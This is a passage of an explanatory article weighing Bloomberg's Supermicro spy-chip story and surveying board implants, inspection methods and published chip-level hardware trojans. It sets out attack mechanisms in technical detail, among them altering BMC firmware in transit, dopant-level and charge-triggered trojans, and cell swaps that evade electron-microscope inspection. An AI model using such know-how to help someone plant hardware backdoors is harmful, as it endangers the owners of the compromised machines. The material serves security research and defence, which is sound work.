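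The argument is weaker if the attackers altered only small batches, but a small, targeted attack is also difficult. In his 2018 post on Securing Hardware, FitzPatrick considered how an attacker might make a chip implant practical on a large scale. He thought cost and concealment were solvable, but wrote that he had no solution for targeting. An attacker who adds the chip during manufacturing puts it on every board, including those of customers the attacker has no interest in, and if ten million boards all contact the same server "everyone will notice". A reader named Lukas, commenting on Schneier on Security in 2021, wrote that altering only one customer's boards would require a second board design, separate programs for the machines that place the components, and advance knowledge of where each board was going. He guessed that hundreds of ordinary workers would end up with access to the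 evidence.

Clive Robinson, another regular commenter, had already given a partial answer under Schneier on Security's 2018 post. Big customers buy in bulk, so a factory may well know whose order it is making. An attacker might then need to alter only a few boards, because each could spread ordinary malware to the servers around it. This makes the attack more plausible, but it fits badly with an article that alleged different batches from several factories and almost 30 affected companies.

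Believers also say that the evidence may be classified, or that the victims destroyed it. Classification would explain why government laboratories and their contractors have published nothing, but it wouldn't obviously stop a foreign customer, a university or someone who bought an old server second-hand from publishing. A company could plausibly have destroyed the evidence to avoid embarrassment, but that can't explain everything, because Mike Janke said that two security firms had examined tampered boards in 2018. Believers therefore have to assume that the government holds the few boards that anyone has identified, that the firms involved can't speak, and that the owners of any others have scrapped them or never noticed.

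That combination is possible, but it would explain almost any failure to find a chip, so it deserves limited credit. Firmware implants faced similar secrecy, yet security companies have published samples and analyses of them. No board with such a chip has surfaced in eight years, which should considerably lower anyone's confidence in the claim, especially in the version with thousands of servers.

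Sceptics also note that Intel, the Pentagon and NASA kept buying from Supermicro. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agency could easily buy the company's equipment for unclassified work while barring it from sensitive networks. The purchases that Robertson and Riley describe were for unclassified work, such as climate research at NASA and Covid-19 research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Adrian Gardner, a former chief information officer at NASA's Goddard centre, told them that the government must keep Supermicro equipment out of its sensitive networks.

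### Joe FitzPatrick's objection to the reporting

FitzPatrick was one of the few people Bloomberg named in its 2018 article. It quoted him as saying that "the hardware opens whatever door it wants", which made him sound like a supporter of the story. Days later he explained his doubts on the podcast Risky Business, and 9to5Mac's *One of Bloomberg’s sources told them Chinese spy chip story* (2018) transcribed much of what he said.

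When Robertson outlined the story in late August 2018, FitzPatrick told him it "didn't make sense", partly because an attacker had easier options. FitzPatrick asked in writing whether there really was an extra component and, if so, whether it was malicious. Manufacturers often put two pieces of silicon, such as a memory chip and a small processor, in one package for ordinary reasons, and an observer could mistake the result for an implant.

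He was most surprised that Bloomberg's sources had apparently confirmed "100%" of what he had described. A reporter who has learned how such a chip might work may put that explanation to a source who knows the case only vaguely. If the source agrees that it sounds right, the article may then present a theory as a confirmed fact. Several honest sources could confirm the same mistake this way.

A Bloomberg spokesperson replied that FitzPatrick was not one of the 17 primary sources and that his quotation described a hypothetical attack. The spokesperson said that sources with direct knowledge of the hardware had "described, confirmed, and elaborated on" how the implant worked. Bloomberg did not answer when 9to5Mac also asked why the confirmed details matched FitzPatrick's theory so closely and why the article's pictures showed a part he had picked from a catalogue.

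FitzPatrick had no inside knowledge of the case, so his objection does not show that the chips did not exist. If the attackers had chosen the obvious design, that would also explain the close match. In a later interview with Fisher, in *Q&A*, FitzPatrick said that "we still don't even know the details of what actually happened". He also argued that no motherboard maker would put a backdoor in every customer's machine, because it would lose all its customers if the secret came out. This is a good argument against a plot by Supermicro itself, which Bloomberg never alleged.

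In a passage that Pixel Envy quotes, Matt Tait bets that officials gave briefings about the 2016 incident with bad Supermicro firmware, and that retellings turned it into "a story about tiny chips that never happened". But a 2016 incident could not have prompted the FBI warning that Kumar dated to 2015, or the Pentagon briefings on added chips, which reportedly began the same year. The older BIOS case or the malware that Intel found in 2014 could have, so a broader version of Tait's theory is still possible.

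According to Pixel Envy, Janke's firm, DataTribe, has funded the industrial-security company Dragos, whose chief executive, Robert M. Lee, has consistently criticised the two reporters. Lee said that they had "routinely shown they struggle on technical details". His criticism does not directly contradict Janke's account, because nobody has said whether Dragos was one of the two firms Janke described.

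### Where the story stands

Sverdlik reported that Supermicro's shares were down more than 40% on the afternoon the first article came out. They had not fully recovered by the end of 2018, though they later rose far above their old level as demand for AI servers grew. According to DatacenterDynamics, the company also moved manufacturing out of China because the reporting had worried its customers. This harm gave Supermicro a strong motive to deny the story, but it is not evidence of whether the story was true.

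Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called on Bloomberg to retract its story in October 2018, and CRN's *AWS CEO Jassy* reported that the head of Amazon's cloud division had made the same call. Bloomberg responded, "We stand by our story and are confident in our reporting and sources" (Fortune, 2018). When Supermicro announced the audit results that December, a Bloomberg spokesperson declined to comment on them to Business Insider (2018).

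*The Long Hack*, Bloomberg's substantial follow-up, did not resolve the original dispute. As Pixel Envy observes, Robertson and Riley neither expanded on the claims about Apple and Amazon nor withdrew them. No retraction, correction or third article with physical evidence has become widely known since then, and any of these would have been major news in the industry. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) describes the US charges of March 2026 against three people linked to Supermicro, but those charges concern the alleged smuggling of AI servers to China and have no bearing on the spy-chip claims.

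## Chips added to a circuit board: whether they work and whether inspection finds them

Several hardware engineers took neither side. They thought a capable attacker could have built roughly the chip Bloomberg described, but that nobody had shown that one did. Wood, of the security consultancy NCC Group, wrote that "we do not know" whether it happened but insisted that it was possible. In slides for the Black Hat Europe conference, FitzPatrick (2018) answered "I don't know" to whether the story was real and "YES" to whether it was possible. Hudson, who did the most detailed technical work, responded with a shrug to the question of whether the story was real.

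Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, told customers that outsiders would find it "virtually impossible" to install and power a chip that could communicate with the BMC, because they would not know the board's secret design. If he was right, Bloomberg's story was false, however many people had confirmed it.

### Trammell Hudson's device

In *Modchips of the State*, Hudson called Liang's claim inaccurate and built a device to show why. An attacker needs to know very little about the board, because the BMC and its flash chip are standard parts and the flash chip's maker publishes a data sheet explaining how the chip communicates. When the BMC starts, it reads its firmware from the flash chip as a stream of bits along a single wire. On the Supermicro board, that wire runs through a resistor with an area of about 1.2 square millimetres. Hudson proposed replacing the resistor with a lookalike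 that lets nearly all the data through unchanged and alters a small part of it.

A device in that position touches only one of the six connections the flash chip normally uses. It has no power supply, so it must run on the current in the data line. It receives no timing signal and no information about which part of the memory the BMC has requested, so it must infer both from the data going past. It cannot send data of its own and can only change ones to zeros, by interrupting the line.

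That last restriction determines which data the device can usefully change. Most of the firmware is compressed code, a fairly even mix of ones and zeros, and a careless change to it would stop the BMC from starting. But blank flash memory reads as all ones, and the area where the BMC keeps its settings has plenty of it. The device can turn some of those ones into zeros to make the BMC read almost any data. Hudson used this to insert a replacement for a settings file whose contents the BMC runs as commands during startup.

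The commands only printed a message to prove that they had run. When Hudson tried the attack on an emulated BMC, it worked about half the time. He told the audience that it worked "maybe 1 in 8" times on real hardware, and later corrected this to about 1 in 80. At that rate, an attacker would need about 55 restarts for an even chance of at least one success, and a BMC may go for months without restarting. Failed attempts could also draw attention if they left the BMC unable to start.

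The prototype was slightly larger than the resistor. It used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure. Hudson attached it with external wires, according to TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*. It probably also had its own power supply, since an FPGA usually needs far more power than a data line could provide. Hudson demonstrated the central step, altering firmware in transit, but did not build an implant that could pass for a resistor.

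Hudson, with some irony, calls the remaining problems "a simple matter of engineering". That seems fair for size. Wood points out that manufacturers already sell capable microcontrollers in packages 1.5 mm across, and a custom chip could be smaller. Reliability is harder to judge. A well-funded team could surely do better than 1 in 80, but its chip would have to scavenge power and work out the timing for itself, and Hudson's results give little idea of how well such a chip would perform.

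### What Theodore Markettos inferred from the pictures

Markettos, writing on Light Blue Touchpaper, considered the different arrangement shown in Bloomberg's animation, a six-pin component on Supermicro's B1DRi board, in an empty space meant for an alternative flash chip. Six pins would be enough for the four SPI wires and two power connections, so this chip would avoid most of the restrictions on Hudson's. Markettos also downloaded the board's BMC firmware from Supermicro's website. It contained unencrypted processor code, and from what he could find, this type of BMC did not require a valid signature before running new firmware.

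He then suggested how a simple chip could have a large effect. The BMC's startup program included an option to fetch its operating system over the network. If that option was enabled, which he called "a substantial if", the implant would only need to alter a few instructions to make the BMC download the attacker's software. The implant could stay small because the complicated code would be stored elsewhere. However, the download would have to get past the customer's firewall, and would fail on a properly isolated management network.

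Markettos, who did not build or test anything, concluded that the story "seems to pass the sniff test" but warned that there were "few facts, and much supposition". A hardware designer objected in the comments that a chip placed where the animation showed it would rest on the board's insulating coating and connect to nothing. A reply conceded that the attacker would have to change the board's layout before manufacture. Another commenter thought Markettos had mistaken an orientation mark on an ordinary radio component in Bloomberg's picture for a silicon chip. FitzPatrick wrote on Securing Hardware that there was "no doubt" the images were mock-ups. Markettos's analysis is good evidence that the board was vulnerable to such a chip, but the pictures he started from are not evidence that one existed.

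### Monta Elkins's firewall and the games consoles

Hudson had also found an easier approach on another manufacturer's server board, where the BMC had a console for engineers that gave full control without a password. An implant connected to that console could enter commands as an administrator would, without the difficult timing. He had not found the corresponding connection points on the Supermicro board.

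In 2019 Monta Elkins, who works for the security firm FoxGuard, used a similar approach on a Cisco firewall. Schneier on Security's *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer* (2019) quotes the cost: a $150 soldering tool, a $40 microscope and some $2 chips. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, describe the result. The chip communicated with the device through its serial port, triggered a password reset and changed the firewall's settings to let an attacker in from outside. (Harrison, the lead author, works for Bloomberg L.P., which owns the news organisation, though the review does not defend the article.)

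Elkins's implant went further than Hudson's by giving the attacker control of the machine. But he soldered it by hand onto a finished product, and it was about 5 mm across, larger than a grain of rice. According to HotHardware's *Spy Chips, The New Security Threat That's Planted Like Tiny Hardware Bugs*, he could have used a smaller chip but chose this one because it was easier to program. He thought most administrators would not notice it. That is plausible, because few of them ever open a firewall. A trained inspector with a photograph of a genuine board would have a much better chance of finding it.

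Elkins also argued, as Boing Boing quotes him, that if he could do this, someone with a budget of hundreds of millions must have been doing it for some time. The low cost makes it more likely that a spy agency could plant such a chip, but it doesn't follow that one has, because an agency with that much money has other ways into a network. Both Elkins and Hudson acknowledged that software attacks can often give just as much access.

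Games consoles provide better evidence that added chips can work reliably. Owners of Microsoft's original Xbox fitted "modchips" to run software that Microsoft had not approved. Harrison and colleagues report that some of these chips altered the console's startup code as the processor fetched it, which is the principle behind Hudson's device. But the owners installed the chips themselves, so the chips did not need to be tiny or hidden.

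### Whether signature checks stop these chips

Harrison and colleagues argue that most of these attacks would fail if the BMC checked a digital signature on its firmware before running it, which is a standard precaution. Altered firmware fails this check however small or well hidden the implant. They therefore think researchers have spent too much effort on finding added chips and too little on designing boards that would withstand them.

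Wood is less confident because some devices read their firmware twice, once to check the signature and again to run the code. An implant can let the genuine data through the first time and alter it the second time, and NCC Group has built tools that do this. Harrison and colleagues would call that a mistake in how the manufacturer implemented the check, and they admit that such mistakes are common. Hackers repeatedly defeated the checks on the first two generations of Xbox, in one case by briefly disturbing the processor's reset signal just as the processor compared two values. But Microsoft learned from these failures, and when the review appeared in 2024, Harrison and colleagues knew of no modchip for the third generation, the Xbox One.

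Signature checks can therefore protect a BMC well if the manufacturer implements them carefully. In 2018, though, Wood wrote that BMCs from ASPEED, Supermicro's supplier, had no such check. This defence would not have protected the boards in Bloomberg's story.

### Getting the chip onto the board in a factory

None of these demonstrations involved a factory. Hudson visited two factories in China, neither of them Supermicro's, to see what an attacker would have to change. A chip that needed new holes or copper traces would require altered design files, and an automatic camera compares each bare layer with the intended design before the layers go together. A chip buried between the layers, which Bloomberg reported in one case, would be harder still to add, because workers would have to insert it while pressing the layers together, when factories do not normally install components. Electrical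 testers would then check the finished board's connections, so someone might have to alter the test equipment as well.

Swapping one small part for another during assembly looks much easier, because the board stays the same. Factories already do this for profit. One company told Hudson there was a "100% chance" that the factory would load cheap parts into its machines if nobody from the company was there to supervise. This is the strongest practical argument for Hudson's design over the six-pin chip. But Hudson's design doesn't fit Bloomberg's account well, because Bloomberg described a chip that was not part of the original board design.

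The cost of the chip would probably not deter a government. d'Antoine (2022), in *The Secret Life of Supply Chains*, cites estimates by the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang of tens of thousands of dollars for an implant wired inside another chip's package, and hundreds of thousands for a smaller type. The larger gap in the evidence concerns covert use at scale. An attacker would need thousands of implants that survive the factory's tests, work in the customer's data centre and stay unnoticed for years, and no published experiment comes close to testing this. Like FitzPatrick, Hudson doubted that altered boards could be confined to one customer, and thought intercepting a shipment would be easier.

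### Why reading the flash chip misses Hudson's device

Reading the flash chip can expose a firmware implant, but Hudson's device does not alter the firmware stored there. An inspector's reader also does not trigger the device, because it reads the chip in a different pattern from the BMC at startup.

Watching the data while the server starts may not help either. The flash chip still sends the correct data, and the change happens after the data reach the false resistor. An instrument connected on the flash chip's side will therefore record a normal startup. Hudson says the inspector would have to measure the signal at the BMC's contacts, which are under the chip and much harder to reach.

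Hardware has no equivalent of the fingerprint (or hash) that lets a user confirm that a downloaded file is genuine. Huang's bunnie studios post *Supply Chain Security Talk* explains that the nearest equivalent would be to take the hardware apart and inspect every transistor and wire, which is impractical and would probably destroy it. Inspectors therefore have to rely on partial checks.

### Cameras, electrical tests and X-rays

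A camera can find an extra component quickly if the inspector has a reliable reference for what the board should look like, but buyers often lack one. Manufacturers revise boards and substitute parts, and they leave empty spaces so that one design can serve several products. FitzPatrick told his audience that their boards would not exactly match even the best available schematics. In *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking*, Hoque, Yang and colleagues (2020) designed malicious circuits out of ordinary transistors and resistors because an inspector without a reference design would have little reason to question them. They expected an attacker whose victim had a reference to use the board's inner layers instead.

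Ordinary electrical tests can miss a dormant implant. FitzPatrick describes a microcontroller that he and a colleague programmed to behave exactly like a simple logic chip, except that it also stored the last 1,024 bits it had processed. A test of the logic chip's normal function would not distinguish the two.

X-rays are better at finding added chips. Hudson says they would expose a chip between the board's layers, or one disguised as a resistor, because a real resistor contains no silicon circuitry or fine connecting wires. They would therefore probably reveal his own device if the inspector examined the right part closely. They are less useful against a counterfeit chip that replaces a genuine one, because both contain silicon. They also don't reliably reveal an extra chip hidden inside another chip's package. d'Antoine reports that an inspector can't see the extra chip from above while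 the package is on the board, and would probably have to remove the package and image it from the side.

Experts disagree widely about how long inspection takes. Days after Bloomberg's article, the University of Florida (2018) publicised a claim by Mark Tehranipoor, director of its hardware-security institute, that its system of optical scans, microscopy and X-rays could have identified the rogue part in "seconds to minutes". In one assessment that d'Antoine describes, by contrast, the team took about 950 X-ray images of each motherboard, and inspectors with 10 to 15 years' experience analysed every image twice. Each board had about 76 parts that presumably contained active circuitry.

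The two figures may describe different tasks. Software can compare a board with a known good one very quickly, while a person without a reference must work out what each part is for. But Tehranipoor also co-wrote the 2024 review, which is much more cautious. It found that few papers measured how well detection methods work against realistic attacks, and that most researchers tested their methods on examples they made up themselves.

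The first implant would also be much harder to find than later ones. Once investigators published a photograph of a real one, owners of the same model could look in the same place. As Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?* points out, Bloomberg's pictures were only illustrations, so nobody outside the alleged investigation has known exactly what to look for.

### The River Loop teardown

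The security firm River Loop Security (2018) examined Supermicro motherboards after the article appeared. It had no schematic, so its engineers took the machines apart and traced the copper connections with scans and electrical probes. They looked for components linking parts of the board that had no reason to communicate, and paid special attention to anything connected to remote management. They X-rayed some areas for buried parts. They also compared the contents of the memory chips with archived firmware, but this would not have caught a device like Hudson's.

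The teardown turned up no suspicious chips. Hudson says that d'Antoine, who worked on it, noticed places where the labels printed on the board did not match the components. One component sat on a pad meant for testing, which might convince an amateur that it was an implant. An X-ray showed that it was an inductor, a coil of wire.

This is modest evidence against the claim that such chips were common. It is better evidence that boards nobody has tampered with contain strange features, so a second-hand report of an "extra component" is less convincing unless someone identified what the component did. River Loop warned that even a perfect check of one board provides no assurance about ten thousand others from the same production line.

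### Electrical fingerprinting

A cheaper method might let inspectors check more boards. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) measures the impedance, or resistance to alternating current, of the network of copper and components that distributes power around a board. The impedance changes with frequency in a pattern that depends on everything connected to the network, so an added chip slightly alters the pattern. The inspector measures the unpowered board at several points, compares the impedance curves with those from genuine boards, and flags any board that differs from the genuine ones by more than they differ from each other.

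In the main test of added chips, the researchers made five genuine and five altered copies of the Arduino Due, a small hobbyist board. With three or more measuring points, the method identified all five altered boards and raised no false alarms. With only one point, accuracy ranged from 62% to 91%, depending on where they measured.

The perfect score is encouraging, but five boards is a very small sample. A method that caught only 55% of altered boards would catch all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). An Arduino is also far simpler than a server. Zhu and colleagues tested a desktop computer's motherboard with hundreds of components, but they did not add an implant to it. They compared boards from two legitimate production lines that used different versions of one transistor, and the method separated them without error. This sensitivity is impressive, but it also means that a buyer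 whose reference boards came from one line would get a false alarm on every board from the other.

The method needs genuine boards for comparison, which may be unavailable if the attacker altered the whole production run. More importantly, it assumes that an implant draws power from the board's power network. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that a device powered by data signals could avoid detection, but they thought it would be difficult to build and knew of no reported case. Hudson's design is powered this way.

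### How many boards an inspector must check

Suppose that an attacker has altered a fraction *f* of a large number of boards, and that inspectors choose boards at random and recognise every altered one they examine. Each board has a probability of 1 − *f* of being clean, so the probability that all *n* boards in the sample are clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered board, this must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

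n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole board. If the attacker altered 1% of the boards, the inspectors need 299. If the attacker altered 0.1%, they need 2,995. As a rough guide, the answer is 3 divided by *f*.

Real inspectors will miss some altered boards. If they recognise an altered board with probability *d*, the chance that any given board leads to a discovery falls from *f* to *f* × *d*, and the formula becomes

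n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − fd)

| Chance of recognising an altered board | 1% of boards altered | 0.1% altered | 0.01% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 50% | 598 | 5,990 | 59,914 |
| 10% | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

If inspectors are half as likely to recognise an implant, they need to sample roughly twice as many boards. At d'Antoine's rate of 950 X-ray images per board, a sample of 299 boards would require about 284,000 images and a sample of 2,995 about 2.8 million, and experts would analyse each image twice. A quicker method reduces the work per board, but inspectors usually recognise fewer implants with it and so need a larger sample.

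False alarms add to the work of inspection. If 0.1% of boards were altered, a sample of 2,995 would contain about three with implants. If the method wrongly flagged 1% of clean boards, inspectors would also have to investigate about 30 clean boards, perhaps by taking them apart.

The formula also assumes that each altered board gives inspectors an independent chance of detecting the alteration. This assumption fails if the method cannot detect a particular design at all. An inspector who only reads flash chips has a *d* of zero against Hudson's device, and could check every server without finding one. Examining a smaller sample with several methods may therefore reveal more than examining a huge sample with one.

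A small clean sample rules out little. If ten boards chosen at random all pass a perfect inspection, we can be 95% confident only that an attacker altered fewer than about 26% of the boards, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. To do the same calculation for the "representative sample" that Supermicro had audited, outsiders would need to know its size and how well the tests detect implants.

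## Malicious changes inside a chip: what researchers have built and what inspection misses

An implant on a circuit board is a separate object that a camera or an X-ray may reveal. A hardware trojan is a malicious change inside a chip that belongs on the board, where it sits among thousands or millions of legitimate circuits. Researchers have published designs for such trojans since about 2008, and in 2016 one group reported making a processor that contained them. Others have tested how well inspectors can find such changes, and their success depends heavily on how carefully the attacker chooses them.

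### Trigger and payload

Chips do their work with logic gates, tiny circuits that combine ones and zeros. Suppose a processor has a wire that carries a 1 when the running program has permission to read protected memory, and a 0 when it does not. An attacker inserts an OR gate into that wire. An OR gate outputs 1 if either of its inputs is 1. Its first input is the original permission signal. Its second comes from a small added circuit that outputs 1 only when a secret 64-bit number appears on the processor's data lines. The result is

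access = permission OR (data = secret number)

The circuit that recognises the number is the trigger, and the OR gate is the payload. Until somebody sends the number, the second input stays at 0 and the chip works as its designers intended. Testers who tried a billion random values every second for a year would have less than a 0.2% chance of finding the number.

But recognising a 64-bit number takes dozens of gates, which an inspector with a microscope might notice. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a trade-off in which a more complex trigger is harder to detect by testing but has a larger effect on the surrounding circuit, so inspection is more likely to expose it. Much of the research since 2008 has been about ways to avoid this trade-off.

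### A processor with a hidden mode

In 2008 King, Tucek and colleagues added a hidden "shadow mode" to the Leon3, a processor whose design is public (*Designing and implementing malicious hardware*). In this mode the processor runs whatever instructions the attacker supplies, with full privileges and out of sight of the operating system. Earlier trojans had each carried out one fixed attack, such as leaking an encryption key. Shadow mode required 117 extra lines in the design's source code and 1,341 extra gates, an increase of 0.08%.

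They used it to build a login backdoor. The attacker sends the server an unsolicited network packet. The operating system has to read the packet before discarding it, and the bytes set off the trigger as they pass through the processor. The processor then loads the rest of the packet as hidden instructions and keeps them in a reserved part of its cache, the small, fast memory on the chip, so almost nothing shows up outside the chip. These instructions change the result of the password check so that anyone who types "letmein" can log in to any account. The hidden code removes itself after a successful login.

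The backdoor worked on a full Linux system running at 40 MHz on an FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip that Hudson used in his prototype. A second attack, which collected users' passwords and sent them out over the network, ran only in a simulator. Leaving the backdoor permanently active slowed the machine by 13% on average, which an administrator might notice. Using it briefly to steal a file slowed the machine by 1.34%, barely more than the 1.32% measured when the team logged in with the real password and took the same file.

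This remains one of the most worrying demonstrations, because the attacker can get in from outside and change the attack later by sending a different packet. However, King's team edited the processor's source code, which a factory does not normally receive. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues objected that a malicious factory usually has only the finished layout, where it may be impractical to find space and wiring for so many extra gates, and that optical inspection would easily reveal them. King's result is therefore better evidence of what a disloyal employee at the design company, or a supplier of ready-made parts of the design, could do than of what a factory could do.

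### Changing the silicon without changing the layout

Becker and colleagues designed a trojan that a factory could add without new gates or wires. To make a transistor, a factory adds small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to regions of silicon. Dopants come in a positive and a negative type, and swapping the types in a few places can permanently connect a gate's output to the power supply. An inverter normally turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, but after this change it always outputs 1. The metal wiring and the outlines of the transistors look unchanged.

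A gate that always gives the same output sounds more like a fault than a backdoor. The first target was a circuit where constant values do great damage and are hard to notice, the random number generator that Intel introduced with its Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys. This generator produces each 128-bit number *r* by encrypting one hidden value, *c*, under another, *K*, with the standard cipher AES:

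r = AES_K(c)

The trojan fixes all of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c*. The output still looks random to anyone who doesn't know the fixed bits, because AES produces very different results from slightly different inputs. The attacker knows them, so has only 2ⁿ possibilities to try. With *n* set to 32, that is about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. The output at that setting still passed the standard NIST tests for randomness. The generator also tests itself each time it starts by comparing a short checksum of its output with a stored value. An attacker can get past this check by trying different values for the fixed bits in simulation until the checksum matches, which takes a few billion attempts.

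The weakness is always present, so it needs no trigger. The usual tests cannot distinguish it from proper operation. But it gives the attacker guessable keys, not control of the machine. In the second case study, altered gates leaked an encryption key through the chip's power consumption. That would be less useful against a distant server, because someone would have to measure the power. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), the extended version of the paper, describes this case study more fully. Both case studies were simulations, and the first used a design derived from Intel's, not an Intel chip.

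Within about a year, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) had refuted the claim that optical inspection could not find these trojans. The researchers examined a real chip that used the same principle for a legitimate purpose, to stop competitors from copying it. Under an electron microscope they could distinguish all the relevant dopant combinations, but they had to photograph a layer that can require up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring. Their work also supports Becker's team on one point, by showing that a factory can make circuits of this kind.

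### A2 and its charge-storing trigger

Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan made the trigger smaller. Their trojan contains a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire in the processor switches, a little charge moves into the capacitor, and between switches some leaks away. The voltage stays near zero when the wire switches rarely, but many switches in quick succession push it past a threshold and activate the payload.

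The transfer works in two steps. A small capacitor, C₁, first charges to the supply voltage, V. It then connects to the main capacitor, C₂, which is at a lower voltage, V₀, and the two share their charge. The voltage on C₂ rises by

ΔV = C₁ (V − V₀) / (C₁ + C₂)

If C₂ is ten times as large as C₁, for example, each switch closes one eleventh of the remaining gap. Ignoring leakage, the voltage passes half the supply after eight switches, because (10/11)⁸ ≈ 0.47. An ordinary digital counter would need hundreds of gates to do the same job, but this trigger takes up roughly the space of one. It also resets itself, because the charge drains when the switching stops.

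The team chose a wire that switches when a program divides by zero. Normal software rarely divides by zero repeatedly, but an attacker can easily write a program that does. The payload sets the bit that records whether the running program has full control of the processor. A second version needed two triggers to fire together, so the attacker's program alternated between two kinds of division.

A2 is the landmark demonstration in a manufactured chip. The researchers had the OR1200, a small open-source processor, made at 65 nanometres with the trojans inside, partly because existing software could not fully simulate a circuit that mixes stored charge with digital logic. (The nanometre figure names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller figures mean denser chips.) The attack worked on the finished chips, and a varied set of ordinary benchmark programs did not trigger it.

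An attacker still has to run a program on the machine. This restricts attacks on a company's private server much more than attacks on a cloud server, where any customer can pay to run code. The OR1200 is also tiny compared with a modern server processor. Someone working from the finished layout of a large commercial chip would have to find the right wires among a vast number, without the designers' description of the chip.

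A trojan also needs space on the chip. Designers usually cannot fill a chip completely because they need room for wiring, so they fill the gaps with inactive material. One defence is to leave less usable space. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) reports a contest over layouts for a 7-nanometre process, in which 23 designers in four teams tried to close such weaknesses while three attackers tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. The contest took place entirely before manufacture, so it does not show how many of the resulting trojans an inspector would have found in a finished chip.

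### Comparing four chips with their design files

The best evidence on whether inspection finds such changes comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. The researchers split into a red team, which planted changes, and a blue team, which looked for them without knowing what or where they were. They used four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

Manufacturing trojans would have been expensive, so the red team altered the design files of finished chips instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The blue team then compared the genuine chips with the false designs. For an inspector looking only for differences, this is the same task as comparing altered chips with a true design.

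The red team made ten changes per chip, 40 in all. All of them involved standard cells, the ready-made logic blocks from which designers assemble digital chips. On each chip, four changes added logic cells where the design should have had filler, and six swapped one logic cell for another.

The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, then photographed the cells in the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. The 65-nanometre chip alone took 4,225 images, according to CASA's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Software then aligned the images with the design file and cut out the image of each cell. It searched for added cells by checking for vias, the vertical connections to the wiring above, in places that should have held only filler. It also compared each cell with another that carried the same label to find any that had been swapped.

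The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It caught every added cell on all four chips and every swap on the three chips with larger feature sizes, but missed three of the six swaps on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust and debris. The university's announcement rounds the false alarms to 500 and puts the total at "more than 1.5 million" cells, while the researchers' slides give 3,410,580. Neither explains the difference. With either total, false alarms affected well under one cell in a thousand.

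For added cells, these results are encouraging and suggest that inspection would have some chance of catching a trojan like A2, because it also puts circuitry where the design has filler. The figures for swaps are less certain. Detecting three out of six is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate anywhere between about 12% and 88%. More importantly, the red team placed its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would pick the cells that are hardest to tell apart.

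### Invisible inversions

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to find out what such an attacker could do. The 2023 study had left two possible explanations for the misses at 28 nanometres. The images might have been too poor, in which case a better microscope would help, or some cells might look alike.

The researchers assume an attacker who acts after an honest company has finished its design and can only replace one standard cell with another from the same library, the factory's catalogue of available cells. This restriction makes the attack easier to carry out because the factory doesn't need to change its process and nobody needs to organise a conspiracy. One employee with access to the design files could do it, as could an outsider who intercepted the files on the way to the factory.

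To compare cells, the researchers recorded only where the vias were in the images. They lined up 50 examples of each type of cell and kept a via only if it appeared in most of them, which removed dust and other noise. They then scored every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions by the share of vias that matched. If 12 of 16 vias coincide, the score is 0.75, and a score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

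Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at the three larger sizes, and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. But every library contained some pairs that were nearly or completely identical, and most of these were logical opposites, such as an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. The researchers call such pairs "invisible inversions".

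The same work produced a better detector. The 2023 software checked whether a cell looked sufficiently like its label, while the new version checks whether another type of cell fits the picture better. A stray speck that makes a cell look slightly wrong is therefore less likely to cause a false alarm. The table compares the two versions on the 24 swapped cells from the original experiment.

| Chip | Swaps found, 2023 method | Swaps found, 2026 method | False alarms, 2023 | False alarms, 2026 | Pairs with identical vias |
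|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 | 5 |

The new method missed nothing, including the three swaps missed earlier. Dorschel and colleagues write that it also reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their own figures show a reduction on only two. At 65 nanometres, bright blemishes in the images looked like vias, and the method was nearly unusable unless it was used alongside the older one.

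The perfect score applies only to the swaps that the red team made. On pairs of cells with identical vias, the researchers' detector did little better than guessing, and it could only flag every such cell or pass them all. Better pictures of the same kind would not help, because the via patterns in these pairs are the same. So both explanations for the 2023 misses were partly right. Better analysis found those three swaps, but a careful attacker could have chosen others that it would have missed.

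### The Ibex backdoor

To show what an attacker could do with so few options, Dorschel's team took the Ibex, another open-source processor, and looked for the gates that check whether a program has permission for an action. Swapping three XOR-type cells in a 65-nanometre version, or two cells in a 28-nanometre version, made the check always grant permission. The 28-nanometre swaps exchanged inverters with buffers, which pass a signal on unchanged. The old and new cells had matching connections, so the wiring stayed the same.

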